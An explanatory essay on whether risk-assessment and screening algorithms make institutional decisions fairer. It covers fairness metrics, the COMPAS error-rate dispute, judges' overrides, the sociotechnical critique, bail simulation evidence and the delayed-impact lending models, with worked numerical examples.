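# Whether an AI system makes outcomes fairer: the part played by the institution it enters

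## The claim and how fairness is measured

Courts, employers, lenders and public agencies use statistical and machine-learning systems to help them make decisions about people. Some of these systems give a judge or caseworker a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Others sort job applications before a recruiter reads any of them. The practice is older than most of the debate about it. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) in the United States, dates the prediction of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the twentieth century. Fair machine learning, a branch of computer science, grew quickly in the 2010s. Its researchers write mathematical definitions of equal treatment and build systems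 that satisfy them.

A system can satisfy such a definition and still leave the institution that uses it no fairer than before. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that nobody can tell whether a new technology makes outcomes fairer just by looking at how it treats groups, because that also depends on how it interacts with the court, agency or workplace it enters. They treat fairness as a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations through which it has its effects. The CCC workshop took a similar view the same year and added that a tool whose output fails a fairness test may still leave decisions as good as, or better than, those people made unaided.

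Testing either half of this takes some way of putting fairness into numbers. Several are in use, and they often disagree.

### The common metrics

A fairness metric is a number comparing how a system treats groups. The simplest ones use the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If an employer's screening software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6.

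Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidance (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. The software above, with a ratio of 0.6, falls well short. But with only ten applicants on each side, that ratio could easily be luck, so analysts also check whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Under the same provision, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact, the guidelines' term for such a disparity, if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Falling below the threshold does not settle a legal case. Selbst and colleagues point out that the employer may then show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the worker may reply with an equally effective alternative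 that discriminates less.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In 1978, four federal bodies adopted the guidelines that contain it. In June 2026, a Justice Department opinion found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with the main federal statute on job discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US employment commission is close to withdrawing the guidelines and that the White House is reviewing the proposal. The law firm Ogletree noted that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The ratio is only arithmetic, so auditors can keep computing it whatever the commission does.

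Error rates measure whether a tool picked the right people, which selection rates leave out. The best-known error rates concern COMPAS, a commercial risk score from Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's methods page, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

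| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low-risk label | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk label | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low-risk label | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk label | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who nevertheless had a higher-risk label. That is 805 of 1,795 black defendants, or 45%, and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label: 532 of 1,901 black defendants (28%) and 461 of 966 white defendants (48%). COMPAS was about as accurate overall for one group as for the other, but its mistakes ran towards severity for black defendants and towards leniency for white ones. (An arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, all of these rates inherit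 the difference.)

Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the tool's defenders pointed to other metrics. One was calibration, which measures whether a score means the same thing in each group. If 60 of every 100 black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, then about 60 of every 100 white defendants with a 7 should too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found COMPAS approximately calibrated on the Broward data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group.

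Predictive parity is a cruder check that groups together everyone above the cutoff. In the Broward counts, 63% of black defendants with a higher-risk label had a new arrest, fairly close to the 59% of white defendants with that label. Both percentages need some caution, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the dataset was built that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains after the correction.

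Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right about their own metric, because when two groups reoffend at different underlying rates, no imperfect score can give them the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration. A calibrated score can give both groups the same average score among reoffenders, and the same average score among non-reoffenders, only if prediction is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal.

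The arithmetic behind this is short. Write p for a group's reoffending rate, PPV for the share of its higher-risk labels that turn out right, and FPR and FNR for its two error rates. Chouldechova shows that these four always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a hypothetical tool with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would have a false positive rate of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Better engineering could lower both false positive rates, but it could not make them equal while the PPV and false negative rate remained imperfect and equal across the groups.

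So somebody has to choose a metric, and the choice depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a résumé screen wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant has no further chance, but if it wrongly passes one, the employer has only a little extra work at the interview. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. Selbst and colleagues use cases like these to argue that mathematics alone cannot determine which metric to use.

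When auditors report such figures for a tool, most are local fairness metrics, which describe one system's inputs and outputs but not the decisions and effects that follow. Even within those limits, they omit a lot of detail. The CCC report notes that two algorithms with identical false positive and false negative rates can make their mistakes on very different sets of people.

### Score, decision and effect

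When someone calls a risk assessment fair, they may mean the score, the decision a judge makes with it, or the decision's later effect on the defendant's life. These are easy to confuse because in the simplest case the score determines the decision. At a bail hearing, the score doesn't determine whether the court releases the defendant, releases them on bail, or detains them. Selbst and colleagues judge fairness by that decision, whatever probability the judge is shown.

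Chouldechova worked out what happens if a court follows the score mechanically, giving the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In the Broward data, that gap is about 21 percentage points. With penalties of zero and twelve months, black defendants who do not reoffend would therefore receive about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend.

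But she also notes that some agencies use such scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. There a high-risk label is closer to a benefit, and the same gap in false positives would send more of the help to black defendants who did not need it. The score is the same in both cases, so a fairness metric computed on it would be the same too, and only the agency's policy determines which group the mistakes harm.

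Similar decisions can also have different effects. Two groups might have identical detention rates while detention harms one of them far more, for example because its members more often hold jobs they would lose by missing a week. Measuring this means following people after the hearing, which is slower and more expensive than auditing a score. The CCC report noted in 2019 that little work had tried to quantify the effect of algorithms on outcomes, and it warned that indirect effects and feedback loops (a system's decisions shaping the data behind its later ones) can make the real outcome differ from the predicted one.

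### Why "improves" needs a baseline

The natural baseline for judging whether a tool improves fairness is what the institution decided before it had the tool, or what it would have decided without it. These two baselines can give different answers. Suppose a court's racial gap in release rates had been closing by two points a year, from 14 to 12 to 10, and then a tool arrived and the next year's gap was 9. The tool looks helpful compared with the previous year, but the court was on course for a gap of 8 without it.

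The result also depends on which alternative the AI system is compared with. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to compare a proposed risk assessment with the existing human process and with policies that would make the assessment unnecessary, such as default release for people charged with nonviolent offences. A tool might improve on judges' past decisions but still do worse than default release.

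Without a baseline, a failed fairness test is hard to interpret. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers any method of assigning risk, including human judgment. If the underlying rates differ between groups and nobody can predict perfectly, the judges were open to the same kind of criticism before the tool was introduced. A tool's unequal false positive rates are therefore weak evidence against adopting it until someone has estimated the judges' own rates.

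### A worked example

Vendors sometimes guarantee that a risk tool will keep racial disparity under some percentage if it is used with certain thresholds. Selbst and colleagues object that this assumes judges follow the tool's recommendations. Judges sometimes depart from a recommendation, which is called an override. The following invented numbers show how much overrides can affect the disparity.

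Before a court adopts any tool, its judges release 70% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The court then adopts Tool 1, which recommends release for 70% of each group, so the tool's selection rates are equal.

If judges consulted the tool in a random half of cases and followed it there, and decided the rest as they used to, they would release 70% of A and 65% of B. The guarantee of no gap would become a gap of 5 points, weaker than promised but still half the old one. Overrides that differ by group are a more serious problem. Say that judges accept Tool 1's release advice for 95% of the A defendants who receive it but only 80% of the B defendants. Where the tool advises detention, they release anyway in 20% of A cases and 10% of B cases. For group A this gives

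0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725,

and for group B

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.590.

The court now releases 72.5% of group A and 59.0% of group B. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 13.5, and group B is slightly worse off than before the court bought the even-handed tool.

Tool 2 scores worse on the metric, recommending release for 70% of group A and 64% of group B. This time, in both groups, judges follow its release advice 95% of the time and release 5% of the people it advises detaining. The release rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 68.0%, for group A and 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.05, or 62.6%, for group B. The gap is 5.4 percentage points, roughly half of what it was with no tool.

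| | Group A released | Group B released | Gap (points) | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges before any tool | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 0.86 |
| Tool 1's advice | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Decisions with Tool 1 | 72.5% | 59.0% | 13.5 | 0.81 |
| Tool 2's advice | 70.0% | 64.0% | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| Decisions with Tool 2 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 5.4 | 0.92 |

So the tool with the worse metric gives the more equal outcome. An auditor who saw only the two rows of advice would have recommended Tool 1. An auditor who applied the four-fifths threshold to the decisions would have objected to neither tool, since 0.81 just clears it. That auditor would have missed that Tool 1 widened the gap, which is visible only by comparison with the top row.

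The metric still matters, although the example changes the tool and the judges' behaviour together, and the behaviour has the larger effect. If the judges who treated both groups alike used Tool 1, they would release 68% of each group, with no gap. If the judges who overrode unevenly used Tool 2, they would release 72.5% of A and 54.8% of B, a gap of 17.7 points. With either set of judges, Tool 1 produces a smaller gap than Tool 2. The ranking reverses only if judges override the two tools in different patterns, which could happen if, for instance, one court required written reasons for every override and another did not. Evidence from working courts is needed to show whether real judges' overrides differ by group in this way, and by how much.

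Equal release rates are also only one idea of fairness, and these figures don't show who would have returned to court. Suppose the judges using Tool 1 had information about particular defendants that the tool lacked, and most of the B defendants they detained against its advice would have missed their hearings. Someone who cares about equal error rates might then prefer the wider gap. If those defendants would have returned instead, that person would object to Tool 1's results even more strongly than someone comparing release rates. The release rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data on what defendants did afterwards, and a court can directly observe whether a defendant returns only if it releases them.

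## The argument for judging the whole institution, and the argument for judging the tool

In the worked example, a tool that gave even-handed advice made a court's decisions less equal. Selbst and colleagues think engineers overlook results like this because of abstraction, a habit that computer science courses teach on the first day. Students learn to treat a system as a black box and to describe it by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, leaving out whatever surrounds it. This does no harm when the system is a program that sorts a list, but a description of a risk score then leaves out the court that uses it.

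### Where to draw the box

Selbst and colleagues compare three ways of deciding what counts as part of the system, which they call frames. In the algorithmic frame, an engineer has records of past defendants, each with a label such as "missed a court date", and checks how well a model predicts the labels of new ones. The engineer can't ask about fairness in this frame, because the only standard is how well the records predict the labels. In the data frame, the engineer can also question the records and labels, for example by asking whether an arrest means the same thing in two neighbourhoods. The engineer can then compare error rates between groups and adjust the data or the model until a chosen metric is equal across them. Most work on fair machine learning went no further than this when Selbst and colleagues wrote. The sociotechnical frame adds the people who act on the model's output,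 such as the judge who uses a bail tool.

A little algebra shows why leaving out the judge matters. Let r be the share of a group that the tool recommends for release. Judges follow that advice in a share a of those cases, and they also release a share b of the people the tool would detain. The group's release rate is then

ar + b(1 − r).

If a and b are the same for groups A and B, any gap in the tool's advice reaches the court's decisions multiplied by (a − b), so it cannot grow. But if judges treat the groups differently, a tool with equal recommendations still ends in a gap of

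(a_A − a_B)r + (b_A − b_B)(1 − r).

This is the source of Tool 1's 13.5-point gap. A vendor can measure r before selling the tool, but the differences in brackets depend on the judges, and a vendor who has never studied them has no basis for promising a maximum gap. Even a judge who treats everyone alike can push the gap above the promised maximum by applying a stricter cutoff than the vendor assumed, because the disparity may be larger at that cutoff.

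### Five traps and what to do about them

Leaving out the judge is one of five mistakes, or "traps", that Selbst and colleagues describe:

- The framing trap is failing to model the whole system over which fairness has to hold, for example by testing a risk score without the judge who reads it.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail, and even two courts may differ enough for that.
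- The formalism trap is taking a formula for the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political argument. (It is illegal to fire someone for her race and often legal to fire the same person for another reason, though the outcome is identical.)
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the institution it enters.
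- The solutionism trap is never asking whether the best answer involves technology at all.

They advise designers to work through the list backwards. For a pretrial tool, that means asking first whether a court that wants fewer people in jail needs a risk score. If it does, a pilot study can show what judges do with the scores before the whole court depends on them. Defence lawyers should have a formal way to contest a score, and the designers should write down their value judgments so that others can reconsider them later. Designers who follow this advice will abandon some projects. Two years later, in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) described researchers in fair machine learning as increasingly open to abandoning projects, for instance facial recognition for the police.

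### How a tool changes the institution around it

The ripple effect trap matters most to the argument, because a designer could avoid the framing trap with a good model of today's judges and still be wrong about how judges will behave next year. Without a risk score, a probation officer makes a recommendation and the judge forms her own view of whether the defendant will return. Once she is given a score, she may defer to it because a number looks more rigorous than her impression, or she may resent a private company's influence on her courtroom. The probation officer's opinion may count for less. Judges' first reactions may not last, since people treat a novelty differently from something they see every day.

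In 2019 these were mostly predictions. Selbst and colleagues supported them with older research on other technologies, which describes several ways an institution can change.

One argument for judging the whole institution is that groups inside it use a new system to strengthen their own position, as when managers buy software to monitor their subordinates. Rob Kling, a computer scientist who studied computing in workplaces, called this reinforcement politics. His *Computerization and Social Transformations* (1991) drew on case studies from welfare agencies, urban planning, accounting, marketing and manufacturing, and remarked that despite the talk of revolution, careful studies often had trouble finding substantial social change. Agre (2002) proposed a similar "amplification model" for the Internet in politics, in which people use a technology to pursue goals and relationships that their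 institution has already organised. On this view, risk scores would give a court some help with whatever it was already set on doing, whether that was detaining people or carrying out reform.

The most detailed case is the sociologist Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two hospital radiology departments in Massachusetts, which he called Suburban and Urban, that had just begun using CT scanners. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells it closely. Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, plus two technologists who didn't. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through. The technologists knew more about CT than these doctors, quietly taught them and sometimes even interpreted scans for them. The doctors, anxious about mistakes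 and confused by the machine, grew hostile and then withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions.

At Urban, the doctors knew CT and the eight technologists came from X-ray and other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own instructions and at times took over the controls. The technologists couldn't see a pattern in this, so they kept asking what to do, and the doctors became convinced that they weren't trying to learn. When inexperienced radiologists began rotating through Urban too, they asked the technologists for help, and the two groups started to share the work. Doctors there still kept more of their traditional authority throughout Barley's 37 weeks of observation.

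Only Suburban hired technologists who could already work the scanner, although Selbst and colleagues call the two hospitals "otherwise identical". Black and colleagues build their explanation on this kind of difference in expertise. Their computer model of the two departments suggests that the benefits of a new technology arrive fastest when expertise in running it is balanced between the occupations involved. This lesson is practical because an organisation can check who understands a machine before switching it on. The study covers only two departments, and it examined who made the operating decisions, not whether patients got fairer treatment. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, notes that several later studies also found that the same technology had very different consequences in highly similar organisations.

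People also change their behaviour in response to being measured or scored, which sociologists call reactivity. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), studied how American law schools responded to a magazine's annual rankings. The schools shifted money and staff time towards whatever the rankings counted, and some gamed the numbers. Selbst and colleagues see the same possibility in COMPAS, which relies partly on a questionnaire. One question asks how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested, and defendants can easily guess which answer lowers the score. If the developers fitted their model to honest answers, its scores will be misleading once defendants learn to answer strategically. The model could also become less fair without any change to its code, if one group has lawyers who explain the questionnaire and another doesn't.

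A score can also lead decision-makers to neglect goals that nobody has quantified. At sentencing, a risk score estimates how dangerous a person is, which bears mainly on incapacitation, or keeping offenders where they cannot harm the public. Selbst and colleagues count at least six other purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A judge who has a figure for dangerousness but none for the prospects of rehabilitation may come to sentence mostly on dangerousness. Comparing groups might not reveal this, because the shift could affect every group equally.

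Finally, new people can take over a tool and give it a new purpose. Suppose a county adopts a risk score to release more defendants, and a local election brings in officials who want to keep more of them in jail. They could do so by lowering the cutoff in the same software. The developer's validation study would still be accurate, but anyone who used it as evidence that the system is fair would be assuming that the previous government's policy still applied. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers think through such "what if" scenarios in advance.

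These mechanisms give good reason to doubt that a metric computed before deployment will describe the court afterwards. But each of them could make the court more or less fair, so they give no reason to expect it to become less fair.

### The same argument in engineering terms

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, reach a similar conclusion from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. They borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Michael A. Jackson. The requirement, R, is the state of affairs that people want in the world. The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave, as far as the machine and the world around it can both register that behaviour. K stands for assumptions about the world the machine will enter. A specification does its job only if, together with those assumptions, it guarantees the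 requirement:

S and K together imply R.

In the worked example, S is "recommend release equally often for both groups", R is "release both groups equally often", and the missing K is "judges treat the advice alike for both groups". A fair S is enough when K is true, but if K is false, an engineer can prove that the software meets S without showing anything about R. Kulynych and colleagues complain that most fairness research states S in detail and never writes down K or R.

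Their own example is a hypothetical policing algorithm that distributes officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for members of a minority, a fair distribution still does that minority more harm. The false assumption is that an hour of patrol has the same effect on everyone.

R can also be too narrow. A home-rental platform might treat all its guests equally while pushing up rents for neighbours who never use it. Kulynych and colleagues describe such cases by comparing a system's true social benefit with the version the provider has written into the specification. Even a well-meaning provider that chooses the best available settings by its own version achieves less than it could have with the true one. For a certain class of smooth benefit functions, they show that this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the provider's error, so halving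 a small error would cut the shortfall to about a quarter. This is mildly encouraging for people who work on tools, because slightly wrong assumptions do little damage, at least within that class, but the omissions that worry Selbst and colleagues, such as the judge, are not slight.

The scheme does not specify how often K fails. Someone who prefers to test tools can accept the whole scheme and still argue that the sensible response is to check K, and that even a flawed machine is easier to check than a judge.

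### The case for judging the tool

Without algorithms, American criminal justice is already inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). Judges differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and a single judge's treatment varies from day to day. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of release decisions, rather than from differences in defendants' risk of misconduct. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make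 decisions*.

An earlier experiment had found laypeople about as accurate as algorithms at predicting reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn straight away whether each prediction was right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

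Human bias is also very hard to prove. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that a manager accused of discrimination may lie, and that an honest one may not know why he chose as he did, because people often construct their reasons afterwards. A court that sees a gap in hiring rates therefore has to guess at its cause. It can test an algorithm by changing one feature of an application, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether the score changes. It can also examine the procedure that builds the scoring model from data, which the paper calls the trainer, to find out which records went in, who was missing from them, and what outcome the designers chose to predict. If a firm trained its model to predict past managers' ratings when it could have used sales, an investigator can find that out and the firm can change it.

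They also describe a correction that only an algorithm could make reliably. Suppose some teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black students than the students deserve. A model with access to race can learn that black students earn better college grades than their letters suggest and adjust for it, while a model without that access treats the letters as equally accurate for all students. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) observe that rules against collecting such data can conflict with technical methods that need it to prevent discrimination. In their review of 310 articles, they favour the institutional side of the argument but also warn against remedies that ignore how the algorithms work.

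Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that society needs safeguards against the biases of the people who build algorithms, not against the algorithms themselves. But in their argument, algorithms offer an advantage in transparency only if regulators make firms keep the training data and the model and hand them over for examination. Otherwise, they say, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. So the case for judging the tool also relies on an institution with record-keeping rules and investigators who have the skill and authority to use them.

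They discuss overrides only briefly. To keep the argument simple, they contrast human decisions with algorithmic ones, noting that in mixed systems a person who overrides the algorithm reintroduces human ambiguity. But a well-regulated court would at least have a record of every override, whereas no court has a record of when bias affected an unaided judge's rulings. Anyone who wants to measure a and b in the formula above would need the override record.

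### What the bail simulation measured

Some of the evidence on this side of the debate comes from bail hearings in New York, where state law directed judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that risk. It used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers then ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated a policy of detaining those with the highest risk.

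In the version of the study published in 2018, this policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% while detaining as many people as the judges had, or it could detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. In the study, "crime" mostly refers to missed court dates. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The gains come from better sorting, because the judges had released many high-risk defendants and jailed many low-risk ones. After training a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, the researchers concluded that judges tend to treat noise as information. Most of the benefit would go to black and Hispanic New Yorkers, who at the time made up nine in ten people in the city's jails.

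A simulation like this lacks outcomes for the defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers' main check relied on New York's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm choose which of them to detain until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices. It is therefore hard to dismiss the result on the grounds that the judges knew something about the jailed defendants that was missing from the files.

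But the simulated policy replaces the judge. It detains defendants according to the algorithm's ranking, and nobody can override it. Courts that adopt risk scores almost always leave the decision to a judge, who receives the score as advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that a tool can predict well without outperforming judges, and can outperform them without improving their decisions when they use it as advice. It concludes from the field evidence so far that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Defenders of the tool may take that as a reason to restrict overrides, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a court that allows them would see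 anything like the simulated gains.

The simulated tool also differs from the ones in use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, appear to rest on simple additive formulas. One common measure of such tools is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended or missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

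The bail researchers themselves wrote that the value of machine learning depends on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions and about which costs and benefits count. Their results show that New York's judges left a great deal of room for improvement. The simulation was not built to estimate how much of that improvement a court would achieve by giving those same judges a score.

### Whether a whole institution can be evaluated

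There is still a practical objection to judging the whole institution. Police decide whom to arrest, prosecutors decide what to charge, and employers decide whether to fire someone who has spent a week in jail. If fairness belongs to the whole system and that system has no boundary, nobody can finish evaluating it, and requiring a complete evaluation would count equally against every tool and every reform.

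Selbst and colleagues concede part of this. They write that it is impossible to design for every social contingency, and that a box drawn around everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. But they argue that a box containing at least one technical and one social element will give better results than a purely technical one, provided the researchers say what is inside it.

The worked example supports them up to a point. Adding a single social element, the judges' overrides, put Tool 2 ahead of Tool 1, but adding a second could reverse that. Suppose the judges using Tool 2 attach cash bail to their release orders, and 5% of the released A defendants and 20% of the released B defendants cannot pay. The share who go home is then 0.680 × 0.95, or 64.6%, for group A and 0.626 × 0.80, or 50.1%, for group B, a gap of 14.5 points. If the judges using Tool 1 never require cash bail, Tool 1's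 gap stays at 13.5 points and it is ahead again.

So adding one social element to the analysis does not guarantee a better answer. Selbst and colleagues partly concede this elsewhere in the same paper, warning that when too much of the context is unknown, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. The part of their reply that holds up is the demand to state the boundary of the system being judged. "Equal recommendations", "equal release orders" and "equal numbers going home" are separate, checkable claims, and a vendor that says only that its tool is fair leaves unclear which one it means.

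The objection also loses force when the question is comparative. An evaluator choosing between a tool and its baseline needs to consider only what would differ between them. If the police arrest the same people in the same way whether or not the court has a risk score, their practices matter very little to that choice, even though they matter a great deal to justice. In a randomised trial, the researchers don't even have to list the relevant differences. If they randomly provide the score at some hearings and not others, the results include the effects of whatever judges and lawyers do in response, for as long as the researchers follow the defendants.

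### Fair administration of an unjust institution

Some critics think even a complete evaluation of this kind would miss the main problem. It could show that a court detains both groups at equal rates without showing whether the court should detain these people at all.

Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), distinguishes formal from substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns whether a single decision treats groups alike. Substantive fairness also covers the social hierarchy that put the groups in different positions beforehand, and how much the decision hurts those already worse off. Green uses this distinction to reinterpret the proofs that no imperfect score can satisfy every fairness metric when groups' underlying rates differ. He treats them as a reason to address why the rates differ and how much harm follows from a high score.

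The harm is often easier to change. In the sentencing example based on Chouldechova's result, cutting the harsher penalty from twelve months to one would reduce the average extra time for black defendants who do not reoffend from about two and a half months to about six days, without changing the score.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2022) builds on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. For Young, an injustice is structural when many people, most of them acting within accepted rules, together produce conditions that hold a group down. Her best-known example is a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord or official has wronged her. Kasirzadeh argues that fairness metrics mostly derive from theories about how to distribute goods and leave out structural injustice. A tenant-screening algorithm could have equal error rates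 for every group while the woman in Young's example still had nowhere to live.

Kulynych and colleagues go further. They say that when a machine allocates unsafe housing, everyone who receives it is badly served, however evenly it is shared out, and that claims about a fair specification are "meaningless" where the setting is structurally unjust. That seems too strong. If a city is going to allocate bad housing anyway, it matters to the people who will live there whether one group gets all of the worst of it. And a policy that really did jail 42% fewer people would be an enormous benefit to those it kept out of jail, even in a system that should not have been jailing them.

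Green's reply to that last point is in an earlier paper, from 2018, where he argued that risk assessments are a poor instrument for challenging incarceration, partly because they make locking people up for what they might do look scientific. A county that buys a good algorithm may stop asking whether it needs pretrial detention for minor charges. Whether this happens is an empirical question about ripple effects, which the bail simulation cannot measure. Its headline figures compare an algorithm with judges, not with default release for nonviolent charges, which requires no prediction.

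## Mathematical models of what a fairness metric leaves out

Measuring how a tool changes an institution can take years. Using a mathematical model is quicker. A researcher writes down how a decision affects people, imposes a fairness metric and works out what happens next. This can show how a rule that equalises a metric might leave a group worse off, and which quantities somebody would have to measure to find out whether it does. The results depend on the model's assumptions, so they can't show that banks or police departments really behave this way.

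### Loans that lower credit scores

Approving more loan applicants from a disadvantaged group sounds like a way to help that group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that it depends on who gets the extra loans. In their model, a bank sees a credit score for each applicant and lends to everyone above a cutoff. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them. Their simulations use a gain of 75 and a loss of 150, so if a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

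75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan raises an applicant's expected score only if p, the probability that they repay, is above two thirds. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying will probably repay, but a loan still lowers their expected score by 15 points. Applicants the bank rejects keep the same score.

The bank needs a higher probability of repayment, p, to break even than the borrower does. In one version of the simulations, a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, so it profits on average only when p is above 0.8. A bank that only maximizes profit will therefore never make a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score, but it will also turn away people with a p between two thirds and 0.8, who would gain from a loan on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more can get loans to those people, but it can also lead the bank to lend to people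 with a p below two thirds, whose scores would fall on average.

An invented group B has 100 loan applicants. Twenty of them repay with probability 90%, thirty with probability 70% and fifty with probability 40%. If they get a loan, the expected change in each applicant's score is +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points, respectively.

| Approval rate in group B | Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
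|---|---|---|
| 20% | The 90% applicants | +10.5 |
| 50% | The 70% applicants as well | +12.75 |
| 80% | Thirty of the 40% applicants as well | −5.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve, which rises at first and then falls. In the example, once the approval rate passes about 54%, group B does worse than it would with a purely profit-seeking bank, and above about 71% its average score goes down.

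Where a rule of equal approval rates lands on this curve depends on the other group. Suppose 80% of group A repay with probability 90% and the rest with probability 30%. With no rule, the bank approves 80% of A and 20% of B. With the rule, it chooses the most profitable common rate. If a repaid loan earns 1, each extra good loan in group A earns 0.5 on average. Each extra loan in group B loses 0.5 on average when the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, and 2 once the bank reaches applicants with a 40% chance. If A has more than four times as many applicants as B, as it does when B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank makes more by accepting those losses than by lending less in A. It therefore lends to 80% of both groups, and B's average score falls. If B makes up 30% of applicants, the bank approves 50% of both groups, and B does better than it would without the rule. Liu and colleagues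 prove a general version of this result, in which a small enough group ends up with an approval rate that suits the larger one.

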